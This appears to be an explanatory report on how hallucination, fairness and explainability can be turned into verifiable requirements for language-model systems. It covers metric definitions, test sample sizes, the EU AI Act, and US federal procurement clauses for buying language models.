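# Measuring hallucination, fairness and explainability as requirements for language-model systems

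## What it takes to turn a named quality into a testable requirement

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies build chatbots, search assistants and coding tools around such models. The organisations that buy or regulate these systems want few hallucinations (made-up statements), fair treatment of different people, and some explanation of why the system produced a given output. Demands like these are quality requirements, which many engineers call "non-functional requirements". They specify how well a system must do its job, while functional requirements specify what it must do, such as answer questions about a staff handbook.

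The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), lists contracts, calls for tender and certification among the uses of quality requirements. The standard warns that if a requirement is unclear, people will interpret, implement and evaluate it differently. Requirements must therefore be verifiable, meaning that someone can confirm with objective evidence that the system meets them. NASA gives its engineers a checklist for this. One item is whether compliance can be measured, and another lists unverifiable words, including "safe", "adequate", "robust", "quickly" and other words ending in "-ly".

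A tester can check the requirement "the system responds within 200 ms" by timing the interval from when the request arrives to when the response leaves, then comparing it with 200 ms. The parties still have to agree on details, such as how many users there are at once and whether the limit applies to every response or to 99 in 100, but nobody disputes what a millisecond is. "The system hallucinates rarely" is harder to test because it doesn't say how often is too often. NASA's list of unverifiable terms rules out "rarely" because it includes words ending in "-ly".

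A requirement with a numerical threshold must also define the quantity being measured. Suppose a company buys an assistant that answers employees' questions from the staff handbook, and the contract requires a hallucination rate below 2% but doesn't define that rate. A rate is at least the right kind of quantity, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input, and Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering for Large Language Models*, consider it unrealistic to demand identical ones.

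### Hallucination, fairness and explainability

"Hallucination" can mean a failure of factuality, which is agreement with facts about the world, or of groundedness, which is agreement with a source text that the model received. Papers on summarisation often call groundedness "faithfulness". Suppose an assistant is given a handbook that promises 20 days of leave, but a new law has raised the minimum to 25. The answer "20" is grounded but wrong, while "25", answered from memory, is right but ungrounded. Researchers use either meaning. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) counts false or nonsensical information that a model presents as fact, while *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) counts features that a model reports in a given piece of code but a human reviewer cannot find there.

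Unfairness can mean at least three things. Unequal treatment means that the system responds differently to two people who differ only in their group, for instance when the same question arrives under two names. Unequal outcomes can occur even when treatment is equal. The handbook assistant may handle everyone's questions by the same procedure and still misread those of non-native speakers more often. Stereotyping concerns the content of the text and can occur even when no one is making a decision about a person. Not every difference is unfair, however. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that two users of a recommendation system may get different suggestions because of bias or because they have different tastes, and that the usual metrics do not separate the two cases well.

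Finally, an explanation can be faithful (it reflects what produced the output), understandable, or useful for some purpose such as catching a mistake. It can easily have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a model can write a clear and persuasive reason that had no part in producing its answer. The same survey, *Trustworthy Recommendation*, finds that current methods for scoring model-written explanations mostly measure how plausible the text is. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) adds that explainability requirements are difficult for engineers to write because they describe communication with a user but must still be verifiable.

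Two more terms matter for all of these measurements. An abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer or admits that it does not know. Developers can build in abstention with a rule like the one in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025), where the model writes several programs for one task and the system returns an answer only if the share that behave alike reaches a set level. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs, and using one is much cheaper than paying people to grade them.

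### Four levels between a word and a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a remedy from political science, where researchers have long had to put numbers on words like "democracy". They adapt a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, which separates four levels. For the handbook assistant they might look like this:

1. The background concept is everything that people mean by "hallucination", including invented citations, wrong dates and plain nonsense.
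2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer can see: a claim in an answer that no passage of the handbook supports.
3. The measurement instrument is the procedure and its materials, such as a guideline for the people who check answers and a rule for adding up their verdicts. Operationalisation is the step from the definition to this procedure.
4. The measurements are the results, say 14 answers with an unsupported claim out of 1,000.

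Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as their worked example. They first choose the groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities). They then look for linguistic patterns that mark demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and define the measurement as a count of those patterns. After that, they ask who should do the counting: sociolinguists, members of the groups, or crowdworkers, who cost less and may need more training. Writing the definition first lets people outside machine learning argue about it. A disabled reader can object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", which would be much harder if the definition existed only as the behaviour of a trained classifier.

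According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often skip the second level. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, go straight from a broad definition to crowdworkers, who must decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Even an agreed definition can be measured with different instruments. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), suggested a classifier that marks only whether an output contains the patterns. An output with five instances of one pattern would add one to that paper's count and five to the later paper's.

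A crude measure may still rank two models correctly, which gives some support to practitioners who see little reason to improve evaluations that are flawed but roughly work. Their argument is much weaker for a contract, where the absolute score decides whether the supplier has delivered.

A requirement can be vague about more than its concept. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) expresses every measurement task in the form "the amount of a concept in instances from a population". For the assistant, that could be the proportion (amount) of unsupported content (concept) in answers (instances) to the questions that employees ask in ordinary use (population). The population matters because testers who use adversarial prompts, written to provoke failures, and read the result as a rate for typical use are likely to overestimate that rate vastly.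 Before launch, there is no typical use to sample from. Questions borrowed from another product's logs do not fully solve this, as Wallach and colleagues note, because what users type next depends on the system's previous answer.

### Validity and reliability

A metric is a fixed procedure that turns a system's outputs into a number. A buyer can ask how well the metric measures the concept it is named after (construct validity) and how consistently it gives the same result when the same thing is measured again (reliability).

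Doubts about validity are common. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested.

Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, may be a poor measure of fairness. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If BBQ accuracy measures bias, models that do well on it should also do well on other bias tests, but the BBQ ranking was more similar to the rankings from reasoning tests. This does not prove BBQ invalid, because the other bias tests may have their own problems or define bias differently. Still, a buyer who writes a BBQ score into a contract as the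 fairness requirement may largely be requiring reasoning ability. Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for recent commercial models.

A single run of an evaluation does not show how reliable its result is. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.7 could find faults in the written requirements of a complex engineered system, and repeated the evaluation 100 times. The median run caught 33% of the known faults, but the share varied widely between runs. Reliability is also not enough by itself, because a judge that passes every answer gives the same result every time, even when the answers are wrong.

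### What "below 2%" leaves open

The contract's phrase, "hallucination rate below 2%", leaves six things open, and the choice can decide whether the assistant passes.

- The unit. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers of ten claims each, and 100 of the answers contain one false claim. That is 10% of answers and 1% of claims. Both ways of counting are in use, and *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) has a metric for each.
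- The denominator. Out of 1,000 questions the assistant abstains on 500 and hallucinates on 15 of the others. The rate is 1.5% of questions and 3% of answers. (An assistant that always abstains scores a perfect zero.)
- The inputs. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, human reviewers applied one definition to two software projects. They found 1 hallucinated item in 56 for Mattermost, a rate of 1.8%, and 6 in 58 for student code, a rate of 10.3%. Better-structured code may have helped the model. The researchers also suspect that hallucinations were easier to spot in one project than in the other, in which case part of the gap belongs to the reviewers.
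- The reference for truth. This is the choice between the handbook and the world, and the leave question above gets opposite verdicts under the two.
- The judge. It could be a personnel specialist, a crowdworker or a model. Model judges can change their minds: *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) takes 5% as the typical share of verdicts that Claude or Gemini models reverse on a plain rerun, which is more than the whole 2% that the contract allows.
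- The confidence level. The contract does not state whether 2% applies to the answers in the test or to all the answers the assistant will give, nor how sure the buyer wants to be.

With the gaps filled, the requirement might read: "The tester shall draw questions at random from employees' logged questions. Fewer than 2% of the assistant's answers to these questions, excluding abstentions, shall contain a claim that the handbook does not support. Two personnel specialists shall check each answer against the attached guideline. The supplier shall demonstrate the result at 95% confidence." The buyer would want a second requirement that caps abstentions.

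### How many outputs the test needs

Even with a judge who never misses a hallucination or raises a false alarm, the test needs a fair number of answers. The arithmetic comes from medicine, where doctors running small trials often see no side effects and want to know what they can conclude from that. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) sets out the calculation.

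If the true hallucination rate is $p$, one answer is clean with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent answers are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. An assistant that sits exactly at 2% gives ten clean answers in a row about 82% of the time, so ten clean answers prove next to nothing. For 95% confidence the tester needs $n$ large enough that such an assistant would produce a spotless run at most 5% of the time:

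$$0.98^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

So the answer is 149 independent outputs without a single failure. (A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the threshold and gives 150.) The number depends on the confidence level and, far more strongly, on the threshold:

| Threshold | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
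| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

None of these levels is the natural choice. *SignalCount* (2026) uses 90% for estimates of how many records match a query, but a hospital might want 99%.

The 149 answers are a minimum, and a test that size is harsh on the supplier. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1%, half the contract's limit, has only about a 22% chance of giving 149 answers without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the required number of answers to 236. To give that assistant roughly a four-in-five chance of passing, the tester needs about 1,000 answers and can then allow up to 12 failures. The Mattermost result of one failure in 56 is a measured rate below 2%, but at 95% confidence it is compatible with a true rate of about 8%.

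A cruder formula can require testing many more outputs. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) uses a general bound on how far a measured hallucination rate can fall below the true one. The bound holds for any number of failures, but it requires 3,745 outputs with no hallucinations to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 2%.

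Asking the assistant thirty questions five times each yields 150 answers, but they are not independent, because answers to the same question tend to fail together. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of similar prompts in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within each group. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 149 prompts are equivalent to about 78 independent ones. Kaur calls this a first approximation, but any positive correlation makes a run with no failures more likely to happen by luck. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can calculate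 a rate per prompt but not per response, even though responses are what users get.

A supplier can also undermine the calculation by repeating the test until the assistant passes. An assistant that hallucinates in exactly 2% of its answers has about a 5% chance of giving 149 clean answers in a row, but over 20 fresh attempts its chance of at least one such run rises to about 64%. The contract therefore has to fix the number of answers and attempts in advance. If the tester wants to check results during the test and stop once they look good enough, the ordinary confidence interval no longer applies, and *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) points to confidence sequences, which remain valid under such stopping. Judges also make mistakes, and using one that misses half of all hallucinations doubles the required run from 149 clean answers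 to about 299.

Testing more answers does not correct for a badly chosen population of questions. Kaur shows that a test without failures on one set of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another set, unless the tester has some reason to think the two are alike. If the supplier wrote the 149 questions, the system could still have any failure rate on the employees' questions.

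## What laws, standards and contracts ask for

The requirement worked out above for the handbook assistant specifies a definition, a population of questions, a threshold and a judge. Lawmakers and public buyers rarely specify all four. The EU's AI Act and the terms on which US federal agencies buy language models name a property and establish who decides whether a system has it, but they set no numerical threshold. The technical standards meant to fill in the details mostly leave the threshold to the user too.

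### The AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy"

The accuracy requirement in the EU's 2024 AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and public services, and products such as medical devices that an outside body must check before sale. A language model that grades exams would be high-risk, but the handbook assistant probably would not.

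Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Commission takes accuracy in the Act to mean how well a system performs the task it was designed for. This is broader than the usual meaning in machine learning, which is the share of predictions that are correct. For a system that answers questions, the broader meaning would presumably include how often it hallucinates.

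The article leaves the choice of metrics to the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) and sets no threshold. The provider must declare the metrics and the levels achieved in the instructions for use. Annex IV also requires the technical documentation to justify the choice of metrics and report accuracy for relevant groups of people as well as overall. Recital 74 of the AI Act ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a level that is appropriate today may not be in three years. In most cases the provider also assesses its own compliance, though national authorities can check afterwards and impose fines.

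Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone is developing such benchmarks.

The Act is just as unspecific about fairness and explanation. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them, but it doesn't name a group fairness criterion (a condition that some statistic, such as an error rate, be equal across groups). Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. "Clear" suggests that the explanation must be understandable. "Meaningful" might also require it to be faithful, though this is less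 obvious, and the Act provides no test for either property.

Providers don't have to meet the high-risk duties yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### What a provider has to choose

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold. Their running example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from images of moles. Its answers are easy to score because each image has a correct label, though it isn't a language model.

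In the example, an app is advertised as 99.8% accurate. If 2 of every 1,000 people screened have melanoma, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 998 times, so it is also 99.8% accurate, but it never finds a cancer. A detector that finds both cancers but raises a false alarm for 20 healthy people is only 98.0% accurate, so a buyer who compared the two on accuracy would choose the program that finds no cancers.

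Other metrics reverse the ranking. Recall is the share of actual melanomas that the system finds, which is 0% for the first program and 100% for the second. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which is 2 out of 22, or 9%, for the second program. Choosing between these metrics means deciding how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary appointment. A developer can write that judgement into the metric by counting each missed cancer as, say, 50 false alarms. This assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against a clinic's time at a fixed rate, which some ethicists dispute.

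Developers often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into a single F-score:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight, but not in proportion, so it is hard to translate a judgement about harm into a value of $\beta$. The detector with 20 false alarms scores 0.17 with $\beta=1$ and 0.33 with $\beta=2$, so if the threshold were 0.25, it would pass only with $\beta=2$. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that reporting the metrics separately is more transparent, although someone must then set a threshold for each.

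What a test measures depends on who is in the test data. Melanoma can look different in different populations. A developer may balance the test set by sex and by ethnicity but still include very few black women, so poor performance for them could go unnoticed. When several images come from one patient, keeping them all in either the training data or the test data gives a better idea of how the system will perform on new patients, but it makes the test set harder to balance on properties of the images.

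The threshold depends on how the system is used. If a hospital uses it instead of a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should do better than dermatologists. If it only helps family doctors decide whom to refer, a lower threshold may be enough. Even if the requirement is "as good as a human", someone must decide whether that means the average dermatologist or the best one.

All four choices also arise for language models, but someone must first decide what counts as an error. Unlike an image, which either shows a melanoma or does not, a page of generated text has no single correct label.

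### The standards that are meant to fill the gap

EU product laws usually state what a product must achieve and leave the technical details to "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Following these standards is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements unless the authorities prove otherwise. The Commission requested AI standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and transparency, and expected the first to appear in 2026.

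The accuracy standard is still a draft, and public listings give it different part numbers. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page of the German standards body, lists prEN 18229-2 as "Accuracy and robustness" and dates the draft January 2027, but the page's summary describes a document about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an undated entry from an EU standards-support project, lists a separate Part 4 on accuracy, prEN 18229-4. The DIN summary may be a clerical error, or the committee may have split the standard and moved accuracy to Part 4. A supplier citing the draft in a contract should first check the number with the committee.

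The standard probably won't specify how accurate a system must be. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure, validate and document metrics. They think it is unlikely to go further because European standards bodies tend to avoid hard value judgments and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. If they are right, a provider could follow the standard in full and still choose a threshold that exposes people to harm.

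International standards on AI quality also set no pass marks. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) is a quality model, a structured list of defined characteristics. It extends the general model for software with characteristics such as robustness, transparency, user controllability and intervenability (roughly, whether an operator can step in to prevent harm). Hallucination fits best under functional correctness, the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision needed. The standard notes that machine-learning systems usually can't give correct results in all circumstances, but it leaves the parties to decide what share of incorrect results is acceptable. ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024) offers guidance on evaluating a system against this model. The standards committee is revising ISO/IEC 25059 and plans to replace TS 25058 with a document on measurement.

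ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), which covers explainability, describes what different groups, such as developers, regulators and end users, may want from an explanation and which methods can provide it. It helps a buyer state the purpose of an explanation, but the buyer must still find a way to test whether a particular explanation serves that purpose.

### Mapping the Act to benchmarks

Researchers have tried to supply the missing metrics. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) collected the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, including those that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. They grouped the requirements under six of the Act's ethical principles, such as "technical robustness and safety" and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". They then translated each requirement into technical requirements in the terms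 of current AI research, looked for existing benchmarks that matched, and ran the resulting suite on 12 language models. They tagged each technical requirement with the legal category it comes from, so users can pick out the ones that apply to a given system.

Nearly all the models did poorly on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, and the smaller ones also did poorly on robustness and safety. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the findings about the benchmarks may have stayed valid longer. Guldimann and colleagues judged the capability tests comprehensive, but found others, such as those for privacy, often too simple and brittle to support a conclusion.

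Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate test for some of the EU AI Act's requirements. The Act's principle of transparency, for example, calls for "appropriate traceability and explainability". They write that engineers can't interpret this requirement unambiguously, because suitable technical tools are lacking and it is unclear how much explanation is "appropriate".

A mapping like this assumes that a research term such as "bias" means the same as the legal term it stands in for, and that each benchmark measures the property it is named for. Guldimann and colleagues mention BBQ among the existing benchmarks for bias, but BBQ accuracy may largely reflect reasoning ability. The mapping also uses tests of models to assess requirements that apply to systems. Under the Act, a high-risk system is assessed in light of its intended purpose, but a benchmark suite gives a model the same questions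 whether a school or a hospital will use it. A score of 0.8 also can't show compliance when the law has no pass mark. Guldimann and colleagues state that their suite is not an official auditing tool and that its results should not be read as legally binding.

### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in US contracts

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), tells agencies how to apply the order and requires new contracts for language models to address two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means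 a model must be nonpartisan, and its developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

The memorandum's truth-seeking principle combines two properties that need different tests. Testers can check truthfulness, meaning factual accuracy, with questions that have known answers. To check whether a model acknowledges uncertainty, they need questions without settled answers, which the model may be right not to answer. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, and the memorandum does not specify how to weigh them. The neutrality principle is difficult to test for a different reason, which is that it concerns what developers intended, and nobody can determine that from a model's outputs.

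OMB sets no metric or threshold for either principle. Agencies must request four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy,
- summary documents about the model, the system or the data,
- guidance for users,
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more evidence may ask for benchmark scores on bias, honesty or accuracy, and for the vendor's bias evaluations, such as tests with pairs of prompts that differ only in political side. The agency then decides whether the model complies. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

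The Department of Energy turned the memorandum into contract language in May 2026. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) consists of a letter to the department's contracting officers and a contract clause for them to use. The letter tells them to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" when they invite offers, but the clause contains none. It requires the contractor to warrant that it developed the system with reasonably designed processes, including "evaluation on appropriate benchmarks". Neither text names a benchmark, so each contracting officer has to decide what to measure and what threshold to set.

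The clause defines neutrality as not systematically favouring or disfavouring a party, ideology or viewpoint in default behaviour. On this point, it is easier to test than the memorandum, because a tester can look for this in outputs without knowing anyone's intentions. Its definition of truth-seeking is less helpful, because it requires the system to be oriented toward "factual, grounded, and accurate outputs" but doesn't specify whether the facts or the source text take priority when they conflict, as they do over the handbook's outdated leave figure.

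The contractor must also test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias. The clause refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who writes the tests. The department judges the results. If it "reasonably determines" that the contractor has materially failed to comply, it can demand a correction plan and then withhold payment, suspend functions or terminate the contract. The contractor must re-verify compliance every year, or as often as the government specifies. The clause doesn't apply to the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories, because the department found research and development too complex to cover yet.

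### The GSA clause and its secret tests

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use. In March 2026 it published a first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the two principles. The government could use its own benchmarks to test a system at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chose, without having to disclose its data or methods. It could suspend a system that performed badly. If it terminated the contract because the contractor had breached the principles, the contractor would have to pay reasonable decommissioning costs.

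This draft also had the most concrete explainability requirement of any of these texts. A system that reasons in steps, retrieves documents or passes queries between models would have to summarise what it did, give a reason for its choice of model, and provide links to its sources with relevant excerpts. An inspector can open a link and see whether the source supports the answer. The summary is harder to check, because the draft didn't require evidence that the listed steps had actually produced the answer.

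GSA published a revised draft in June and received more than 75 comments. Under the draft, the government could still withhold its test methods unless it used the results to terminate a contract. ACT (2026), a trade association for small and medium-sized technology companies, objected that a contractor would learn how the government had tested its model only when the contract was ending. Until then, it could not know whether the model was performing as the government expected. ACT also warned that agencies might interpret the principles differently or change the tests after an election. It accepted that companies might build models to pass a test they knew in advance. It therefore asked for a "high-level and immutable description" of the benchmarks when the parties sign, and a reasonable period to fix any failure.

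ACT also found the neutrality principle unworkable. The June draft prohibited contractors from intentionally embedding ideological judgements, including through the selection of training data. Every developer has to select training data, so on a literal reading almost any model could be in breach.

Other companies argued that the clause put the duty on the wrong party. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that most contractors build on a model that another company runs, so they can't guarantee its neutrality or force its developer to disclose intermediate steps. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the data company Palantir also objected, calling it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how someone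 else's probabilistic system behaves.

GSA issued the final wording at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements have mostly disappeared. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty. The government keeps the right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it determines. It can suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft had allowed suspension until the contractor fixed the problem. The final wording limits the contractor's decommissioning costs to 25% of the value of the affected order.

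A duty to make "reasonable efforts" concerns what the contractor did, so a hallucination rate of 5% would not by itself prove a breach. This partly answers the Coalition's objection, since a company that resells a model can at least configure it carefully. It also means the government could suspend a model after a poor test result even if the contractor had met its obligations.

One duty in the final clause does depend on measured results. The contractor must notify the government within seven days of a change that materially increases bias or degrades the truthfulness of outputs. To know whether a change has done this, the contractor would have to test the model before and after it. If an update raised the hallucination rate from 1% to 2%, the contractor would need about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The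 available reporting on the clause includes no metric for this comparison and no definition of how large a material increase is.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulations without first going through formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA planned to add the clause to its main government-wide contracts on 6 November and that formal rulemaking would follow, so the wording may change again. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier commenters were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

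| Text | Property named | Metric | Threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy for the intended purpose | Chosen and declared by the provider | "Appropriate" level | Usually the provider, then national authorities |
| OMB memorandum | Truth-seeking, ideological neutrality | None; prompt pairs and benchmark scores are optional evidence | None | The agency that buys the model |
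| Department of Energy letter and clause | The same two, redefined | "Appropriate benchmarks", unnamed | Left to each invitation for offers | The department |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | The same two | The government's own benchmarks, undisclosed | None | The government |
| GSA final clause | Accuracy, objectivity, acknowledging uncertainty | Automated assessments on factors the government determines | None; "reasonable efforts" | The government |

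### Is open wording defensible?

Legislators have good reason to leave the metric open in a law like the AI Act. The same article applies to exam graders and melanoma detectors, and a metric that suits one may be useless for the other. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that prescribed metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work across such different uses. Open wording also keeps a law from depending on one technique. If legislators had written BBQ accuracy into the Act in 2024 as the measure of bias, providers would now be legally required to use a score of doubtful validity.

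One complaint is that nobody can check compliance with a word like "appropriate". Under EU product law doctrine, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, legal requirements should be worded precisely enough that providers and authorities can assess compliance even when no technical standard exists. Article 15 probably does not meet that condition for language models. An inspector can check that a provider declared its metrics, justified them and reported results for relevant groups. But if the provider says that a 4% hallucination rate is appropriate for an exam grader, the inspector has little basis in the Act for disputing it except the state of the art. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept the open wording and rely on documentation and on regulators with the expertise to question it. That could work, but only if regulators can challenge a developer's test design.

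The right threshold depends on context, but that is a much weaker reason to leave it out of a contract than out of a law or standard, because the buyer of a particular system knows what it is for. A single hallucination threshold wouldn't make sense in a clause used in thousands of contracts, but buyers can set one in each order placed under that clause. The Department of Energy takes this approach in its letter, which tells contracting officers to set minimum thresholds for each purchase. The approach would work better if the letter also told them to define what the thresholds measure.

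The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, since a supplier could train a model on them and the score would then mean very little. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of an error, the kind of questions, the method of counting or the pass mark. A supplier who knows these can build its own test and find out roughly where it stands. ACT requested roughly this level of disclosure. The June draft let the government withhold the whole test until it was ready to terminate the contract.

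## How engineers and researchers use the terms: interviews, surveys and audits of papers

The AI Act leaves the choice of metrics to providers, and US agencies leave much of it to contracting officers, so the people who build, buy and study these systems decide what to measure. Researchers have interviewed engineers about how they do this, and have audited papers by reading every paper in a defined set and recording how each one uses a term. Interviews can show what people find difficult, and audits can show how much usage varies. Neither can show which definition is best, because a popular definition can still be useless for a particular contract. Most of the interview studies also involved fewer than 15 people, so we can't use their counts to estimate how common a view is in the industry.

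### What engineering teams measure

Habibullah and Horkoff (2021), in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, interviewed ten practitioners in fields from medicine to cybersecurity, about two years before ChatGPT's release. All ten thought quality requirements mattered for a product's success, though some didn't know the term and needed a list of examples first. They could explain how to measure accuracy, for instance with an F-score, but found this much harder for fairness and explainability. They complained of missing baselines, costly testing and not knowing enough about measurement. A safety expert from the car industry knew of no measure that would show whether a machine-learning system was safe.

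The ten interviewees also disagreed about what a quality requirement applies to. Eight mentioned the model, four the whole system and two the data (some gave more than one answer). The difference matters for the handbook assistant, which has to find the right passage before the model can answer from it. If the supplier gives the model the correct passage before testing it, and the buyer tests the complete assistant, they can report very different "hallucination rates". The interviews lasted about half an hour, too short to cover how each person defined each quality, so two people who both named fairness may have meant different things.

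Teams that build products on language models now have more metrics to choose from, but *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) suggests that they still rely heavily on impressions. It describes "vibe checks", in which people try the product and judge whether the answers feel right. One participant said that even their team's systematic scoring was ultimately based on vibes. Vibe checks can help teams decide what to test more formally, but they could hardly be used to settle a contract dispute.

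Some participants also used F-scores, or metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. (Such a metric would barely distinguish "you have 20 days of leave" from "you have 25 days of leave".) Three used model judges, though not all to measure the same property. One judge checked whether a chatbot's answers were grounded in the retrieved text, while another, in a different product, scored "truthfulness and completeness", which is closer to factuality. None of the automated methods was as reliable as the practitioners wanted.

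### Who can tell whether an answer is correct

For *Towards Requirements Engineering for RAG Systems* (2025), Sporsem and Ulfsnes followed a maritime company from 2023 to 2024 while it built an assistant much like the one for the staff handbook. The company certifies that ships comply with regulations, and about 60 case handlers at its helpdesk answer questions from captains and shipping companies. The assistant searched 500,000 past answers for similar cases and used GPT-4 to write a new answer from them. Sporsem and Ulfsnes observed or interviewed eight case handlers and two members of the data science team.

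The data scientists could not define a correct answer in advance, because it depended on the context and only the case handlers knew enough to judge. So they released an early version and watched what happened. One case handler received a draft that was grounded in the company's past answers and would have been very good a few years earlier, but it was wrong because the rule had since changed.

The team tried adding the current rulebook, but the rules were so similar that a question about passenger ships could bring up rules for container ships. One case handler used the word "hallucinates" for answers that include information irrelevant to the question. This is a third meaning, distinct from failures of factuality and of groundedness, because an answer that quotes a real rule for the wrong type of ship is still accurate about the rule and fully sourced.

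Another captain seemed to have a strategic motive for his or her question. The case handler said the straightforward "correct" answer would favour the captain, but the company had to uphold the interpretation shared by certification companies. A fact-checker from outside the industry would probably have accepted the answer she rejected.

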